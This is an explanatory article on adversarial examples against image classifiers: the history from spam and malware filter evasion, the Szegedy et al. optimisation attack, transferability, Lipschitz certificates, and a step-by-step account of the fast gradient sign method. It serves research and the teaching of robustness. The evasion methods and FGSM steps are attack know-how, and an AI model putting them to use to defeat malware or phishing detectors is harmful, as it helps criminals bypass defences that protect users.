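# Adversarial examples and the case for certified robustness: the fast gradient sign method and the attacks that defeated early defences

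## Image classifiers, their gradients and the measurement of small changes

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a machine-learning model misclassify it, without changing its true class. In the standard case, an attacker adjusts the pixels of a photograph by amounts too small to notice, and a network that had labelled the picture correctly now gives it another label, often with high confidence. Researchers have also made adversarial examples for speech recognisers, text classifiers and malware filters, but they have studied images most, as Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) note in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*. Since 2013, some groups have published defences and others have published attacks that defeat them.

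### From pixels to a label

A computer stores a grey-scale image as a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel. A colour image needs three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, scale every number to lie between 0 and 1. The sizes of changes below use that scale.

An image classifier is a function that takes such a list and returns one score for each class it knows. In a neural network the function is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a set of constants, and passes the result through a simple non-linear function (most often one that replaces negative numbers with zero). The weights are what training adjusts. The scores that come out of the last layer are the logits, written $Z(x)$ for an image $x$. They can be any size, positive or negative,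 so a final step called the softmax turns them into positive numbers that add up to 1:

$$F(x)_i = \frac{e^{Z(x)_i}}{\sum_j e^{Z(x)_j}}$$

People treat these outputs as probabilities, and the classifier's answer is the class with the largest one.

Suppose a network with three classes assigns a handwritten seven the logits 4 for "seven", 2 for "one" and 1 for "nine". The softmax turns these into probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. If an attacker lowers the first logit to 3 and raises the second to 5, the probabilities become about 0.12, 0.87 and 0.02. The network then classifies the image as "one", with slightly higher confidence than it originally had for "seven".

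Training also needs a loss, a single number that measures how wrong the network is on a given image. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. In the example, the loss starts at 0.17 and the attacker raises it to 2.14. The loss depends on the size of the logits as well as their order. If the original three logits are multiplied by ten, to 40, 20 and 10, the answer is still "seven", but the loss falls to about two billionths and hardly moves when a pixel changes. The loss then gives an attacker very little information about how to change the image, but the logits remain useful.

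Most experiments in this field use one of three collections of labelled images. MNIST, which LeCun, Cortes and Burges describe in *The MNIST Database*, has 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 numbers. CIFAR-10, which Krizhevsky describes in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, has 60,000 colour images, each 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 numbers, in ten classes such as frog and truck. The most used part of ImageNet has 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 classes.

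### One loss, two gradients

The loss depends on the weights and on the image. Training and attacking differ in which of them moves. Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, the notes to an MIT lecture, write the two problems in almost the same form. Training holds the images and their labels fixed and looks for the weights $\theta$ that make the loss small:

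$$\min_\theta \ \text{loss}(\theta, x, y)$$

An attack holds the weights fixed and looks for a change $\delta$ to the image that makes the loss large:

$$\max_{\delta \in \Delta} \ \text{loss}(\theta, x + \delta, y)$$

Here $y$ is the correct label and $\Delta$ is the set of changes the attacker may make.

Both problems can be solved using a gradient, which is a list of slopes, one for each number that can change. Each slope is the rate at which the loss changes as that number increases slightly. The gradient with respect to the weights has one entry per weight, and training repeatedly moves the weights a small step against it. The gradient with respect to the input has one entry per pixel value. If the entry for a pixel is 0.5, brightening that pixel by 0.01 raises the loss by roughly 0.005. Training programs compute slopes by working backwards from the loss through the layers. An attacker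 can get the input gradient by continuing this calculation back to the pixels, and the whole process takes about as much computation as one training step on one image. The fast gradient sign method of 2014 uses the input gradient once, moving every pixel by the same small amount in whichever direction raises the loss.

Ordinary training offers no protection against adversarial examples, and Mądry and colleagues argue that there was no reason to expect it to. Training is meant to achieve a low average loss on images from the same source as the training data, whereas an attacker looks for the image with the highest loss in a small neighbourhood of a given image. A network with a low average loss can still do very badly on that image, because the source might almost never produce it.

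### What counts as an adversarial example

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, give the usual definition. Take a natural image $x$, a measure of distance $D$ and a small number $\epsilon$. A second image $x'$ is an adversarial example if

$$D(x, x') \le \epsilon$$

and the model misclassifies $x'$. The number $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. The definition rests on an assumption that so small a change never alters what the picture actually shows. If $\epsilon$ is large enough to let an attacker turn a seven into a one by painting out its top bar, then a network that answers "one" has made no mistake.

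An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack must produce a particular wrong class that the attacker chose beforehand. Targeted attacks are harder, and the difficulty varies with the class chosen, so Carlini and Wagner report results for a random wrong class, the easiest wrong class for each image, and the hardest. Papers also differ on whether they include images that the model already misclassified. If they do, an untargeted attack on a classifier that is 80 per cent accurate succeeds on a fifth of the images without changing them.

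A test has to specify what the attacker knows as well as the budget. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a terminology published by the US standards agency NIST, defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, including any defence built into it. Such an attacker can compute input gradients directly. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the inside of the model and can usually only send it inputs and see the outputs, which may be scores for every class or just the final label. This attacker is in a weaker position but can still estimate the gradient from many queries, often fewer than a thousand with recent methods. Another option is to build a substitute model, attack that, and try the results on the real target, since adversarial examples made for one model often transfer to another. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge,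 such as the architecture but not the weights.

Researchers who test defences mostly assume a white-box attacker. Carlini and colleagues support this choice with Kerckhoffs' principle, a long-standing rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works. A defender may keep a small secret that is easy to replace, like an encryption key, or draw fresh random numbers for each input, but should not count on hiding the method, because designs leak. A defence that holds against a white-box attacker also holds against a black-box one under the same budget, but the reverse does not follow.

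Malware filters show why security researchers took an interest in adversarial examples. A malware filter is a classifier that labels files as malicious or benign, and people who write malware try to make it fail. If an attacker can make slight edits to a malicious program that leave it malicious but get it classed as benign, then in Carlini and Wagner's words the attacker "has entirely defeated the malware classifier", however accurate the filter was on earlier files. Only this direction of error matters to the attacker. The change need not be small or invisible, because people don't look at programs the way they look at photographs, but the program must still work.

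Vassilev and colleagues describe two cases that bear on how far real criminals use such methods. In the first, researchers found a universal way to evade a commercial malware detector from the firm Cylance, but Vassilev and colleagues class this as a demonstration that led to no attacks in the wild. In the second, investigators examined 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of phishing pages (fake sites that steal passwords) could not classify with confidence. They found 100 adversarial examples, made by cropping, masking and blurring, with no sign of gradients or optimisation.

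### Measuring the change

For images, $D$ is nearly always one of three distances, written $L_0$, $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ and loosely called norms. The $L_0$ distance is the number of pixels that differ by any amount. In a colour image, Carlini and Wagner count a pixel once if any of its three colour values has changed. The $L_2$ distance is ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value. The $L_\infty$ distance is the largest change to any one value, so a budget of $\epsilon$ lets the attacker change every pixel at once as long as no value changes by more than $\epsilon$.

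The same change can be small in one norm and large in another. Take an MNIST digit and shift all 784 pixels by 0.1. The $L_\infty$ distance is 0.1, the $L_0$ distance is 784, and the $L_2$ distance is

$$\sqrt{784 \times 0.1^2} = \sqrt{7.84} = 2.8$$

Flipping eight pixels of the same digit from black to white gives an $L_2$ distance of $\sqrt{8}$, or about 2.83, which is practically the same as before. But the $L_\infty$ distance rises from 0.1 to its maximum of 1, and the $L_0$ distance falls from 784 to 8. The eight flipped pixels look like a handful of specks, whereas the earlier change looks like a faint haze over the whole picture.

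| Change to a 784-pixel digit | $L_0$ | $L_2$ | $L_\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pixel by 0.1 | 784 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| Eight pixels from black to white | 8 | 2.83 | 1 |
| One pixel from black to white | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A budget therefore has to specify the norm. A claim that a defence withstands changes up to a given $L_2$ length does not cover all changes of the same size in $L_\infty$. The $L_2$ distance also depends on the size of the image. Shifting all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture by 0.1 gives an $L_2$ distance of 5.5, about twice the figure for the digit, although each value changes by the same amount in both images.

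These distances do not measure what a person sees. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, recall that researchers originally kept changes within a small norm to make them imperceptible, but the norm is only a proxy for that. Shifting a photograph one pixel to the left changes many pixel values, some of them by a lot, yet nobody will notice. Painting out the bar of that seven turns it into a different digit, though the $L_0$ distance may be modest. Carlini and Wagner say that no distance perfectly measures similarity as humans perceive it, and they decline to pick a best one.

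Norms are still useful, mainly because they make claims about robustness checkable. A single counterexample would refute the claim that a model resists all changes of at most 0.1 in $L_\infty$, whereas the claim that it resists all changes no one would notice is too vague to refute. Carlini and colleagues grant that the norm-bounded attacker is a highly limited picture of real threats, and that passing such a test does not make a model safe from realistic ones. But they think a model that fails against tiny norm-bounded changes will almost certainly fail against an attacker with more freedom. That makes the norm-bounded test something like a minimum requirement, which is also how Mangal and colleagues defend it.

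### What a failed attack leaves open

A successful attack proves that an adversarial example exists within the budget for a given image, and anyone with a copy of the model can quickly confirm that the model misclassifies it. A failed attack does not prove that none exists, because the attack may have missed one.

Checking every possible small change to an image is infeasible. Even if each pixel of an MNIST digit could only go up or down by $\epsilon$, there would be $2^{784}$ images to check, a number with 237 digits. Random testing helps little. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion, where a million random tests have just under a 0.1 per cent chance of finding even one failure. An attack does far better because it follows the gradient towards images the model misclassifies, but it can still miss adversarial examples that exist. *RobustBench*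 (2020), which introduced a standard benchmark for defences, points out that a badly chosen step size or too few steps can make a model look more robust than it is. A defence can also spoil the gradients that the attack relies on without removing the adversarial examples.

For this reason Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal". The defender has to show that no attack works, including attacks nobody has thought of yet. Failed attacks are evidence of robustness, but the strength of that evidence depends on how good the attacks were, and especially on whether someone designed them for that particular defence.

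The alternative is a proof. Mangal and colleagues call a model locally robust at an image $x$ if

$$\|x' - x\|_p \le \epsilon \implies F(x') = F(x)$$

for every possible image $x'$, where $F$ now stands for the class the model chooses and $p$ says which norm is in use. A certificate is a proof that this holds for a particular image, and the first ones for sizeable networks came between 2017 and 2019. The definition requires only that the answer stays the same. A model can be locally robust at an image it gets wrong, so certified accuracy counts just the test images that have a certificate and a correct answer as well. Failure is ambiguous here too. Many methods of proof are incomplete, meaning that they sometimes find no proof for an image where the model is in fact robust.

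Attacks set an upper limit on a model's true robust accuracy, and proofs set a lower limit. If a model classifies 90 of 100 test images correctly and an attack finds adversarial examples for 30 of those 90, its robust accuracy under that attack is 60 per cent, and the true figure cannot be higher. If a proof method then certifies 40 of the remaining 60 images, the true figure cannot be lower than 40 per cent. Whether the model is robust on the other 20 is unknown. Stronger attacks or better proofs may narrow this gap, but no attack within the same perturbation budget can reduce the lower limit.

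## 2013: small changes that make accurate networks fail

Two groups published gradient-based attacks on neural networks in 2013. A computer security group centred on the University of Cagliari was studying how easily an attacker could get malware past a filter. Researchers from Google and several universities wanted to know what deep networks learn, and their paper introduced the term "adversarial examples". Many later papers date the subject from that paper. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, call this a misconception and date it from 2004, when researchers began to analyse how spammers evade filters. Biggio belonged to the Cagliari group and so has a stake in this, but the earlier papers support the claim.

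### Evading spam and malware filters

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treated spam filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer. The filter, a naive Bayes classifier, gives each feature of a message a score, which is positive if the feature is more common in spam and negative if it is more common in ordinary mail. It blocks the message if the total exceeds a threshold. The spammer can alter features, but each alteration has a cost, since a heavily altered message may no longer sell anything. The spammer therefore looks for the set of alterations with the lowest total cost that brings the score down to the threshold or lower, which Dalvi and colleagues call the "minimum cost camouflage". Suppose a message scores 3 above the threshold. One alteration would lower the score by 3 at a cost of 5, while two others would lower it by 2 and by 1 at a cost of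 1 each. The spammer should make the two smaller alterations, for a total cost of 2, provided that getting the message through is worth more than that. The Google group later posed a problem of the same form for deep networks, with pixels in place of words and the Euclidean length of the change as the cost.

Lowd and Meek's 2005 paper *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* measured how many words a spammer would need to add to a message to get it past a filter. Lowd and Meek trained two kinds of filter on messages that Hotmail users had labelled. Adding random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, because so much spam already contained random words. Words common in news articles or online discussions but rare in spam worked much better, and adding 150 or fewer would get half of the blocked spam past either filter. A spammer who could also send test messages and see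 which were blocked needed only 30. This spammer finds good words by changing a legitimate message one word at a time until the filter blocks it, then testing which single words get the barely blocked message through again when added to it.

Both filters in that experiment were linear, meaning that they added up a fixed weight for each word. Some researchers hoped that non-linear classifiers would be harder to fool. Early in 2013 Šrndić and Laskov attacked their own detector of malicious PDF files, which used a non-linear support vector machine (a classifier that places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples). Biggio and Roli recount that the most aggressive attack Šrndić and Laskov could devise succeeded on 0.025 per cent of the malicious files, and that Šrndić and Laskov credited the non-linearity. But that attack suited linear classifiers, so its failure was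 little evidence of how the detector would fare against an attacker who took the non-linearity into account.

Such an attack appeared the same year, in a paper that counted Šrndić and Laskov among its authors. Biggio, Corona and colleagues, in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, start from a malicious sample $x^0$ and a classifier that computes a score $g(x)$, with high scores meaning "malicious". The attacker solves

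$$\min_x \ g(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x, x^0) \le d_{\max}$$

where $d$ is a distance and $d_{\max}$ the perturbation budget. The attack takes small steps against the gradient of $g$, and whenever a step leaves the permitted region it moves the sample back to the region's edge. Image researchers later arrived at much the same procedure independently and called it projected gradient descent.

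Biggio and colleagues aimed for the lowest score within the allowed amount of change, because a defender can shift the threshold slightly to stop a sample that only just crosses the boundary. They also added an optional term that pulls the sample towards known harmless ones. Without it, the search can end in a region with no training data, where the score is unreliable.

Their main test used 500 malicious and 500 harmless PDF files, each represented by counts of about 100 keywords in the file structure. Removing a keyword can corrupt a PDF, so the attacker could only add them. Five to ten additions were enough to evade a linear support vector machine almost every time, and the non-linear version took somewhat more. An attacker who knew neither the weights nor the training data could train a substitute on 100 files labelled by the target, then use it to design attacks that were only slightly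 less successful against the target. Biggio and Roli call this the first experiment to show that attacks transfer between models, though both models used the same learning algorithm.

The neural networks in this test seemed much more robust, but this was misleading. The gradient of such a network's score contains the factor $g(x)(1-g(x))$, which is about 0.0001 when the score is 0.9999. On most malicious files the gradient was so close to zero that the search stopped after a few steps. When the extra term supplied a direction, the attack evaded the networks far more often. This is an early case of gradient masking, though nobody had designed it as a defence.

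The paper also shows a handwritten 3 that the attack changes until a classifier takes it for a 7. The paper says this classifier was a linear support vector machine, although Biggio and Roli describe the work as the first adversarial examples on MNIST against non-linear algorithms. The non-linear results come from the PDF files, and a later survey, *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), credits them as the first to show that non-linear malware detectors are open to such attacks. The digit attack could change the image by up to the equivalent of turning about 20 pixels from black to white, and nobody asked whether a person would notice the change.

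### Searching for the smallest change

In December 2013, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that changes too small to see could make some of the best image classifiers of the time fail. According to Biggio and Roli, the team was trying to visualise what networks respond to, not test their security, and expected that turning one object into another would take obvious changes to its shape or background.

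For an image $x$ with $n$ pixel values and a chosen wrong class $l$, they look for the change $r$ that solves

$$\min_r \ \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r) = l, \quad x + r \in [0,1]^n$$

where $f$ gives the class the network chooses. The last condition keeps every pixel value valid. The condition $f(x+r)=l$ is difficult to handle because it is either true or false, and gives no hint of whether a failed attempt came close. Szegedy and colleagues therefore replace it with a penalty, the loss the network would incur if $l$ were the correct label:

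$$\min_r \ c\,|r| + \text{loss}(x+r,\, l) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x + r \in [0,1]^n$$

The loss falls smoothly as the network's probability for $l$ rises, so an optimiser can follow its gradient. The attack uses box-constrained L-BFGS, a standard method that keeps each variable between fixed limits. It estimates the loss function's curvature from recent gradients, so it needs fewer steps than plain gradient descent. This is practical because the variables are the pixels, and there are relatively few of them. *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images* (Tabacof and Valle, 2015) repeated the attack with between 784 and 146,523 variables, whereas networks could have hundreds of millions of weights.

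The constant $c$ sets how heavily the optimiser penalises changes to the image. If $c$ is too high, the optimiser barely changes the image and the label stays the same. If it is too low, the network outputs $l$, but the change is larger than necessary. The attack therefore runs the whole optimisation for a series of values of $c$ and keeps the smallest change that works. With the formula above, the largest workable $c$ produces that change. The paper specifies the minimum $c$, which would be right if $c$ multiplied the loss instead. Tabacof and Valle do multiply the loss by $c$. They double a tiny constant until the attack succeeds, then repeatedly halve the interval between the highest value that failed and the lowest that worked.

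This procedure would find the smallest adversarial change if the loss were convex, with a single valley. That guarantee doesn't hold for neural networks, so the search may return a change larger than necessary.

### What the attack achieved

Szegedy and colleagues attacked AlexNet, the network that had won the 2012 ImageNet competition. Their best-known figure shows randomly chosen photographs that AlexNet had classified correctly, beside altered copies that look the same. AlexNet classified every copy as an ostrich. Over 64 examples the average distortion was 0.0065. For the MNIST experiments, the paper defines distortion as the root-mean-square change per pixel value,

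$$\sqrt{\frac{\sum_i (x'_i - x_i)^2}{n}}$$

and if the AlexNet figure follows the same definition, a typical pixel value moved by less than two of the 256 levels in an ordinary image file. They also attacked a network with about a billion parameters that had learned from unlabelled YouTube images, and made a car detector built on it miss cars. They report that the search succeeded on every image they tried, in every network.

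In the MNIST experiments, two networks with two hidden layers had test error rates of about 1.6 per cent. The attack reduced their accuracy on the training images to zero with average distortions of 0.058 and 0.065. The $L_2$ norms of these distortions are about 1.6 and 1.8, less than the 2.8 produced by shifting every pixel of a digit by 0.1. The paper also shows digits with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1, an independent random change to each pixel that is about 16 times as large as the attack's distortions. A person can hardly read these digits, yet the accuracy on them was still 51 per cent, so the direction of a change matters far more than its size.

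The attack also reduced three linear classifiers to zero accuracy, so depth was not the cause. Fooling the most accurate of them took a distortion of 0.062, about the same as for the deeper networks. The linear classifier that took the largest distortion to fool, 0.14, was trained with very strong weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small, but it misclassified 20 per cent of unaltered test digits.

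Szegedy and colleagues briefly tried using the attack to improve training. They mixed a pool of adversarial examples into the training data and continually replaced some of them with new ones. A small MNIST network trained this way misclassified under 1.2 per cent of ordinary test images, compared with 1.6 per cent with weight decay alone. The gain appeared only when they also made adversarial versions of the hidden layers' outputs. They did not report whether the new network was harder to attack.

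### The first tests of transfer between different networks

Szegedy and colleagues tested whether adversarial examples exploit accidents of one network's training by making examples for each of six MNIST models and giving them to the other five. Examples made for the larger of the two deep networks fooled the smaller one 20.3 per cent of the time, and examples made for the smaller fooled the larger 6.6 per cent of the time. Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1, a bigger change, caused no errors in either. Other error rates are high partly because the model was already inaccurate. The linear classifier with strong weight decay misclassified up to 24.8 per cent of the deeper models' examples, but it also misclassified 21.2 per cent of the same digits unaltered.

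The models in that test had all learned from the same images. Szegedy and colleagues therefore split the 60,000 MNIST training images into two halves and trained three new networks. In the table below, networks A and B learned from one half and C from the other. A and C have the same layer sizes, and B has different ones. The researchers made adversarial versions of the test digits with the smallest distortion they could find, about 0.06, then scaled the same changes up to 0.1.

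| Examples made for | Tested on | Error at about 0.06 | Error at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B (same half) | 26.2% | 98% |
| A | C (other half) | 5.9% | 43% |
| B | A (same half) | 6.25% | 96% |
| B | C (other half) | 5.1% | 22% |
| C | A (other half) | 8.2% | 27% |
| C | B (other half) | 8.2% | 50% |
| Gaussian noise | A, B and C | 2.2–2.6% | 2.6–2.8% |

All three networks misclassified about 2 per cent of the unaltered test digits. At the smallest distortion, the examples made for A raised C's error from about 2 to 5.9 per cent, a real but weak effect. The enlarged changes transferred much better, while noise of the same size still did almost nothing.

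The difference probably arises because a search for the smallest change stops just past the first network's boundary. If another network's boundary lies slightly further out, that network still classifies the image correctly. A larger change moves the image past both boundaries. Biggio and Roli make a related criticism of minimal changes, arguing that they are useful for studying how sensitive a network is, but that a real attacker would make the largest change allowed to get a confident wrong answer.

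The experiments showed that transfer happens without showing why. An explanation followed in 2014, based on the nearly linear behaviour that different networks share.

### Rare but close to every image

Szegedy and colleagues were puzzled that a network could classify over 98 per cent of new digits correctly, and so appear to have learned the task, yet misclassify an image very close to almost every digit. They guessed that adversarial examples occupy "pockets" of extremely low probability, and so almost never turn up in a test set, yet are "dense (much like the rational numbers)". There is a fraction between any two numbers, however close, but a number picked at random from a continuous range has zero probability of being one. Szegedy and colleagues added that they did not know how often adversarial examples occur.

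The comparison cannot be literally true. A network's logits vary continuously with the pixels, so if a wrong class has a strictly higher logit than the right one, it stays higher under any sufficiently small further change. Every such adversarial example is therefore surrounded by a small region of other adversarial examples, whereas no interval consists entirely of fractions. By the same reasoning, every clearly correct image has a small region around it with no adversarial examples. The guess could still be right that adversarial regions are rare and that almost every image has one nearby.

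Tabacof and Valle tested how large the pockets are. They made 125 adversarial images for each of three classifiers, two trained on MNIST and one on ImageNet. They then added random noise to each image 100 times at each of several strengths and recorded the label. Moving the images completely out of the pockets took noise considerably stronger than the change that had made them adversarial. The adversarial images therefore lie in regions rather than at isolated points, although the unaltered images kept their labels under much more noise. They suggest that the size of these regions helps explain why adversarial images transfer between networks, since a second network with a slightly different boundary would still misclassify much of the same region.

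Later work also suggests that there are an enormous number of pockets. *Multi-attacks* (2023) finds a single change that, when added to each of more than 100 ImageNet pictures, makes the network assign each picture a class chosen arbitrarily for it. With 1,000 classes and 100 pictures, there are $1000^{100}$, or $10^{300}$, ways to choose the classes. If a suitable change exists for every choice, the space around an image must contain roughly that many pockets. The paper calls this a simple toy theory, so the figure is only a rough indication.

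### How far each layer can stretch a change

Szegedy and colleagues also asked how much a small change to the image could possibly alter a network's output. Suppose two inputs to layer $k$ differ by $r$. The layer has a Lipschitz bound $L_k$ if its outputs can never differ by more than $L_k$ times the length of $r$:

$$\|\phi_k(x) - \phi_k(x+r)\| \le L_k \|r\| \quad \text{for all } x \text{ and } r$$

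When a layer multiplies its input by a matrix $W$ and adds constants, the constants cancel in the subtraction, leaving $Wr$. The bound is then the largest singular value of $W$, the greatest factor by which the matrix can lengthen any vector. Replacing negative numbers with zero never moves two outputs further apart. Max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small patch, doesn't either, so neither step increases the bound.

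The layers act one after another, so their bounds multiply. AlexNet's first layer has a bound of 2.75 and its second a bound of 10, which means that a change of length 1 can have a length of at most 27.5 after both. The paper lists bounds for all eight layers with weights:

$$2.75 \times 10 \times 7 \times 7.5 \times 11 \times 3.12 \times 4 \times 4 \approx 790{,}000$$

This leaves aside the layers that rescale the signals between the others, which have bounds of their own.

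One more step turns the product $L$ into a certificate. If the whole output moves by at most $L\|r\|$, the gap between any two logits changes by at most $\sqrt{2}\,L\|r\|$. Suppose the correct class leads every other class by at least $m$. Then no change can alter the answer as long as

$$\|r\|_2 < \frac{m}{\sqrt{2}\,L}$$

With a lead of 10, the AlexNet figure guarantees the answer only for changes shorter than about 0.000009. Changing one pixel value by one level in an ordinary image file is a change of length 0.004, over 400 times that limit, so the guarantee covers no image that such a file can store except the original. The average distortion in the ostrich experiment corresponds to a length of about 2.5 for an image of 224 by 224 pixels, nearly 300,000 times the limit.

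Szegedy and colleagues noted that a small bound guarantees that adversarial examples cannot exist, but a large one does not show that they do. The bound must be small relative to the lead, however. Dividing all the weights and constants in the last layer by 1,000 would also divide $L$ and every lead by 1,000, leaving the network exactly as easy to fool.

The product is usually much too large, because it assumes that the change leaving each layer points in exactly the direction that the next layer stretches most. Virmaux and Scaman (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, accounted for how these directions line up between layers. For AlexNet, this reduced the product bound of 36 million to an estimate of about 5.5 million, which is still useless as a certificate. A July 2026 review, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, describes the product as easy to compute but typically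 loose.

Szegedy and colleagues suggested penalising each layer's bound during training, hoping this would reduce errors on new images. They did not test the idea, but later certified networks, including those in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021), rely on the product of these bounds.

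## 2014: the linear explanation and the fast gradient sign method

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argued that neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they are too linear. After the results of 2013, most guesses had blamed the extreme non-linearity of deep networks, perhaps made worse by overfitting (learning accidental features of the training images). The paper argued that even a purely linear model can have adversarial examples if it has enough inputs. The same reasoning led to the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an attack that computes a single gradient.

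### Many small changes to a weighted sum

The simplest image classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. If the total $w \cdot x$ is positive it answers with one class, and if negative with the other. When an attacker adds a change $\eta$ to the image, the score becomes

$$w \cdot (x + \eta) = w \cdot x + w \cdot \eta$$

The attacker controls only the last term, which is a sum of one product $w_i \eta_i$ per pixel. An $L_\infty$ budget limits each $\eta_i$ separately, so the attacker can pick the best change for every pixel without considering the others. To raise the score as far as possible, the attacker adds $\epsilon$ wherever the weight is positive and subtracts $\epsilon$ wherever it is negative. In symbols, the worst change is

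$$\eta = \epsilon \, \text{sign}(w)$$

where the sign function replaces each positive number with 1 and each negative number with −1. To lower the score, the attacker reverses every sign. Either way each pixel contributes $\epsilon |w_i|$, and the score shifts by

$$\epsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \epsilon m n$$

for $n$ pixels whose weights have an average size of $m$. The largest change to any one pixel is still $\epsilon$, however many pixels there are, but the shift in the score grows in proportion to $n$.

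Suppose a classifier for 784-pixel digits has weights of either 0.05 or −0.05 and gives an image a score of +2. A sigmoid, the two-class version of the softmax, turns this score into a probability of 0.88 for the correct class. Changing one pixel by $\epsilon = 0.1$ can lower the score by only 0.005, but changing all 784 can lower it by 3.92. The score then falls to −1.92 and the probability to 0.13.

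If the attacker instead moves each pixel up or down by 0.1 at random, about half the changes lower the score and half raise it, so they nearly cancel. The typical shift is $0.005 \times \sqrt{784}$, or 0.14. Bringing the score down to zero would take a shift about 14 times as large, which practically never happens at random. The random change and the deliberate one have the same size in every norm and differ only in their pattern of signs, yet the deliberate one typically moves the score 28 times as far. This explains why the networks of 2013 withstood noise much larger than the changes that fooled them. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) proved more generally that, for linear classifiers, the random noise needed to change the answer is longer than the shortest adversarial change by a factor proportional to the square root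 of the number of inputs (28 for 784 pixels).

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. With the same weights, an attacker could cancel a score of 2 by changing each value by 0.0003, less than a tenth of one level in an ordinary image file. But this calculation assumes that the weights and the score stay fixed as the image grows, which is not guaranteed for a trained classifier. Tanay and Griffin (2016) later called the formal argument unconvincing in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, and the dispute continues.

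Goodfellow and colleagues compare the effect to steganography, the practice of hiding a message inside innocent-looking data. A linear model responds to the signal that aligns with its weights, even when other signals in the image are much stronger. Fawzi and colleagues give a toy example. Every image contains one bright line, vertical in one class and horizontal in the other. Every pixel is also brighter by a tiny amount $a$ in the vertical images and darker by $a$ in the horizontal ones. A linear classifier that adds up the pixels labels every image correctly by overall brightness alone, ignoring the line's direction. If $a$ is 0.001, darkening each pixel of a vertical image by slightly more than 0.001 changes the answer, though the line looks the same. Fawzi and colleagues show that no linear classifier with perfect accuracy on this task has a larger average distance from the images to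 its boundary. A quadratic classifier can use the line's direction because it can multiply pairs of pixels, and in their four-pixel version an attacker has to change the image visibly to fool it.

### From a weighted sum to a deep network

Goodfellow and colleagues point out that engineers deliberately build deep networks to behave much like weighted sums, because nearly linear functions are easier to train. The most common unit only replaces negative numbers with zero. Maxout units, which they used in most of their experiments, output the largest of several weighted sums. Even sigmoid units, whose output levels off at both ends, train well only if their inputs stay mostly in the middle range, where the curve is nearly straight. In lecture slides, Goodfellow (2016) calls modern networks "very piecewise linear".

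A piecewise linear network divides the space of images into regions, and within each region the logits are exact weighted sums of the pixels. The weights differ between regions, so the linear argument applies less well the more they change within the distance the attacker can move the image.

If they change little, the attacker can treat the loss $J$ as a straight-line function of the pixels near the image:

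$$J(x + \eta, y) \approx J(x, y) + \eta \cdot \nabla_x J(x, y)$$

Here $\nabla_x J$ is the input gradient and $y$ is the correct label. The last term is another weighted sum, with the slopes in place of the weights. The best change within the budget is therefore $\epsilon$ times the sign of each slope, and the adversarial image is

$$x' = x + \epsilon \, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x, y)\big)$$

An attacker who moved each pixel in proportion to its slope would leave much of an $L_\infty$ budget unused. Suppose three pixels have slopes of 0.5, −0.002 and 0.03, and no pixel may change by more than 0.1. Proportional changes of 0.1, −0.0004 and 0.006 would raise the loss by about 0.0502. With the sign function, every pixel moves by the full 0.1, and the loss rises by 0.0532. The gain is small for three pixels, but an image can have thousands with slight slopes, and their contributions add up.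 The sign function also keeps the step the same size whether the loss is steep or nearly flat, as long as the slopes are not exactly zero.

*Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2018), which documents a software library of standard attacks, gives a formula for FGSM that omits the sign function and so describes a different attack.

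### The attack in steps

Given a correctly labelled image, a network whose weights the attacker knows, and a budget $\epsilon$, FGSM works as follows:

1. Run the image through the network and compute the loss for the correct label.
2. Work backwards through the layers to get the slope of the loss for each pixel value.
3. Replace each slope with its sign and multiply by $\epsilon$.
4. Add the result to the image.
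5. Clip the new values to the valid range, raising anything below 0 to 0 and lowering anything above 1 to 1.
6. Run the new image through the network and see whether the label has changed.

The last step is necessary because a higher loss does not always mean a wrong answer. For example, the probability of the correct class may fall from 0.9 to 0.6 and still be the largest. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio call every output of such a method an "adversarial image" in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2016), but add that none of their methods guarantees a misclassification.

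Clipping can matter a great deal for images that are mostly pure black and white, because a black pixel cannot get darker and a white one cannot get brighter. If clipping cancelled half of the 784 changes in the worked example, the score would fall by 1.96 instead of 3.92 and end at 0.04. The attack would narrowly fail, and the attacker would need a slightly larger budget.

For a targeted attack on class $t$, the attacker computes the loss as if $t$ were the correct label and moves every pixel in the direction that lowers it:

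$$x' = x - \epsilon \, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x, t)\big)$$

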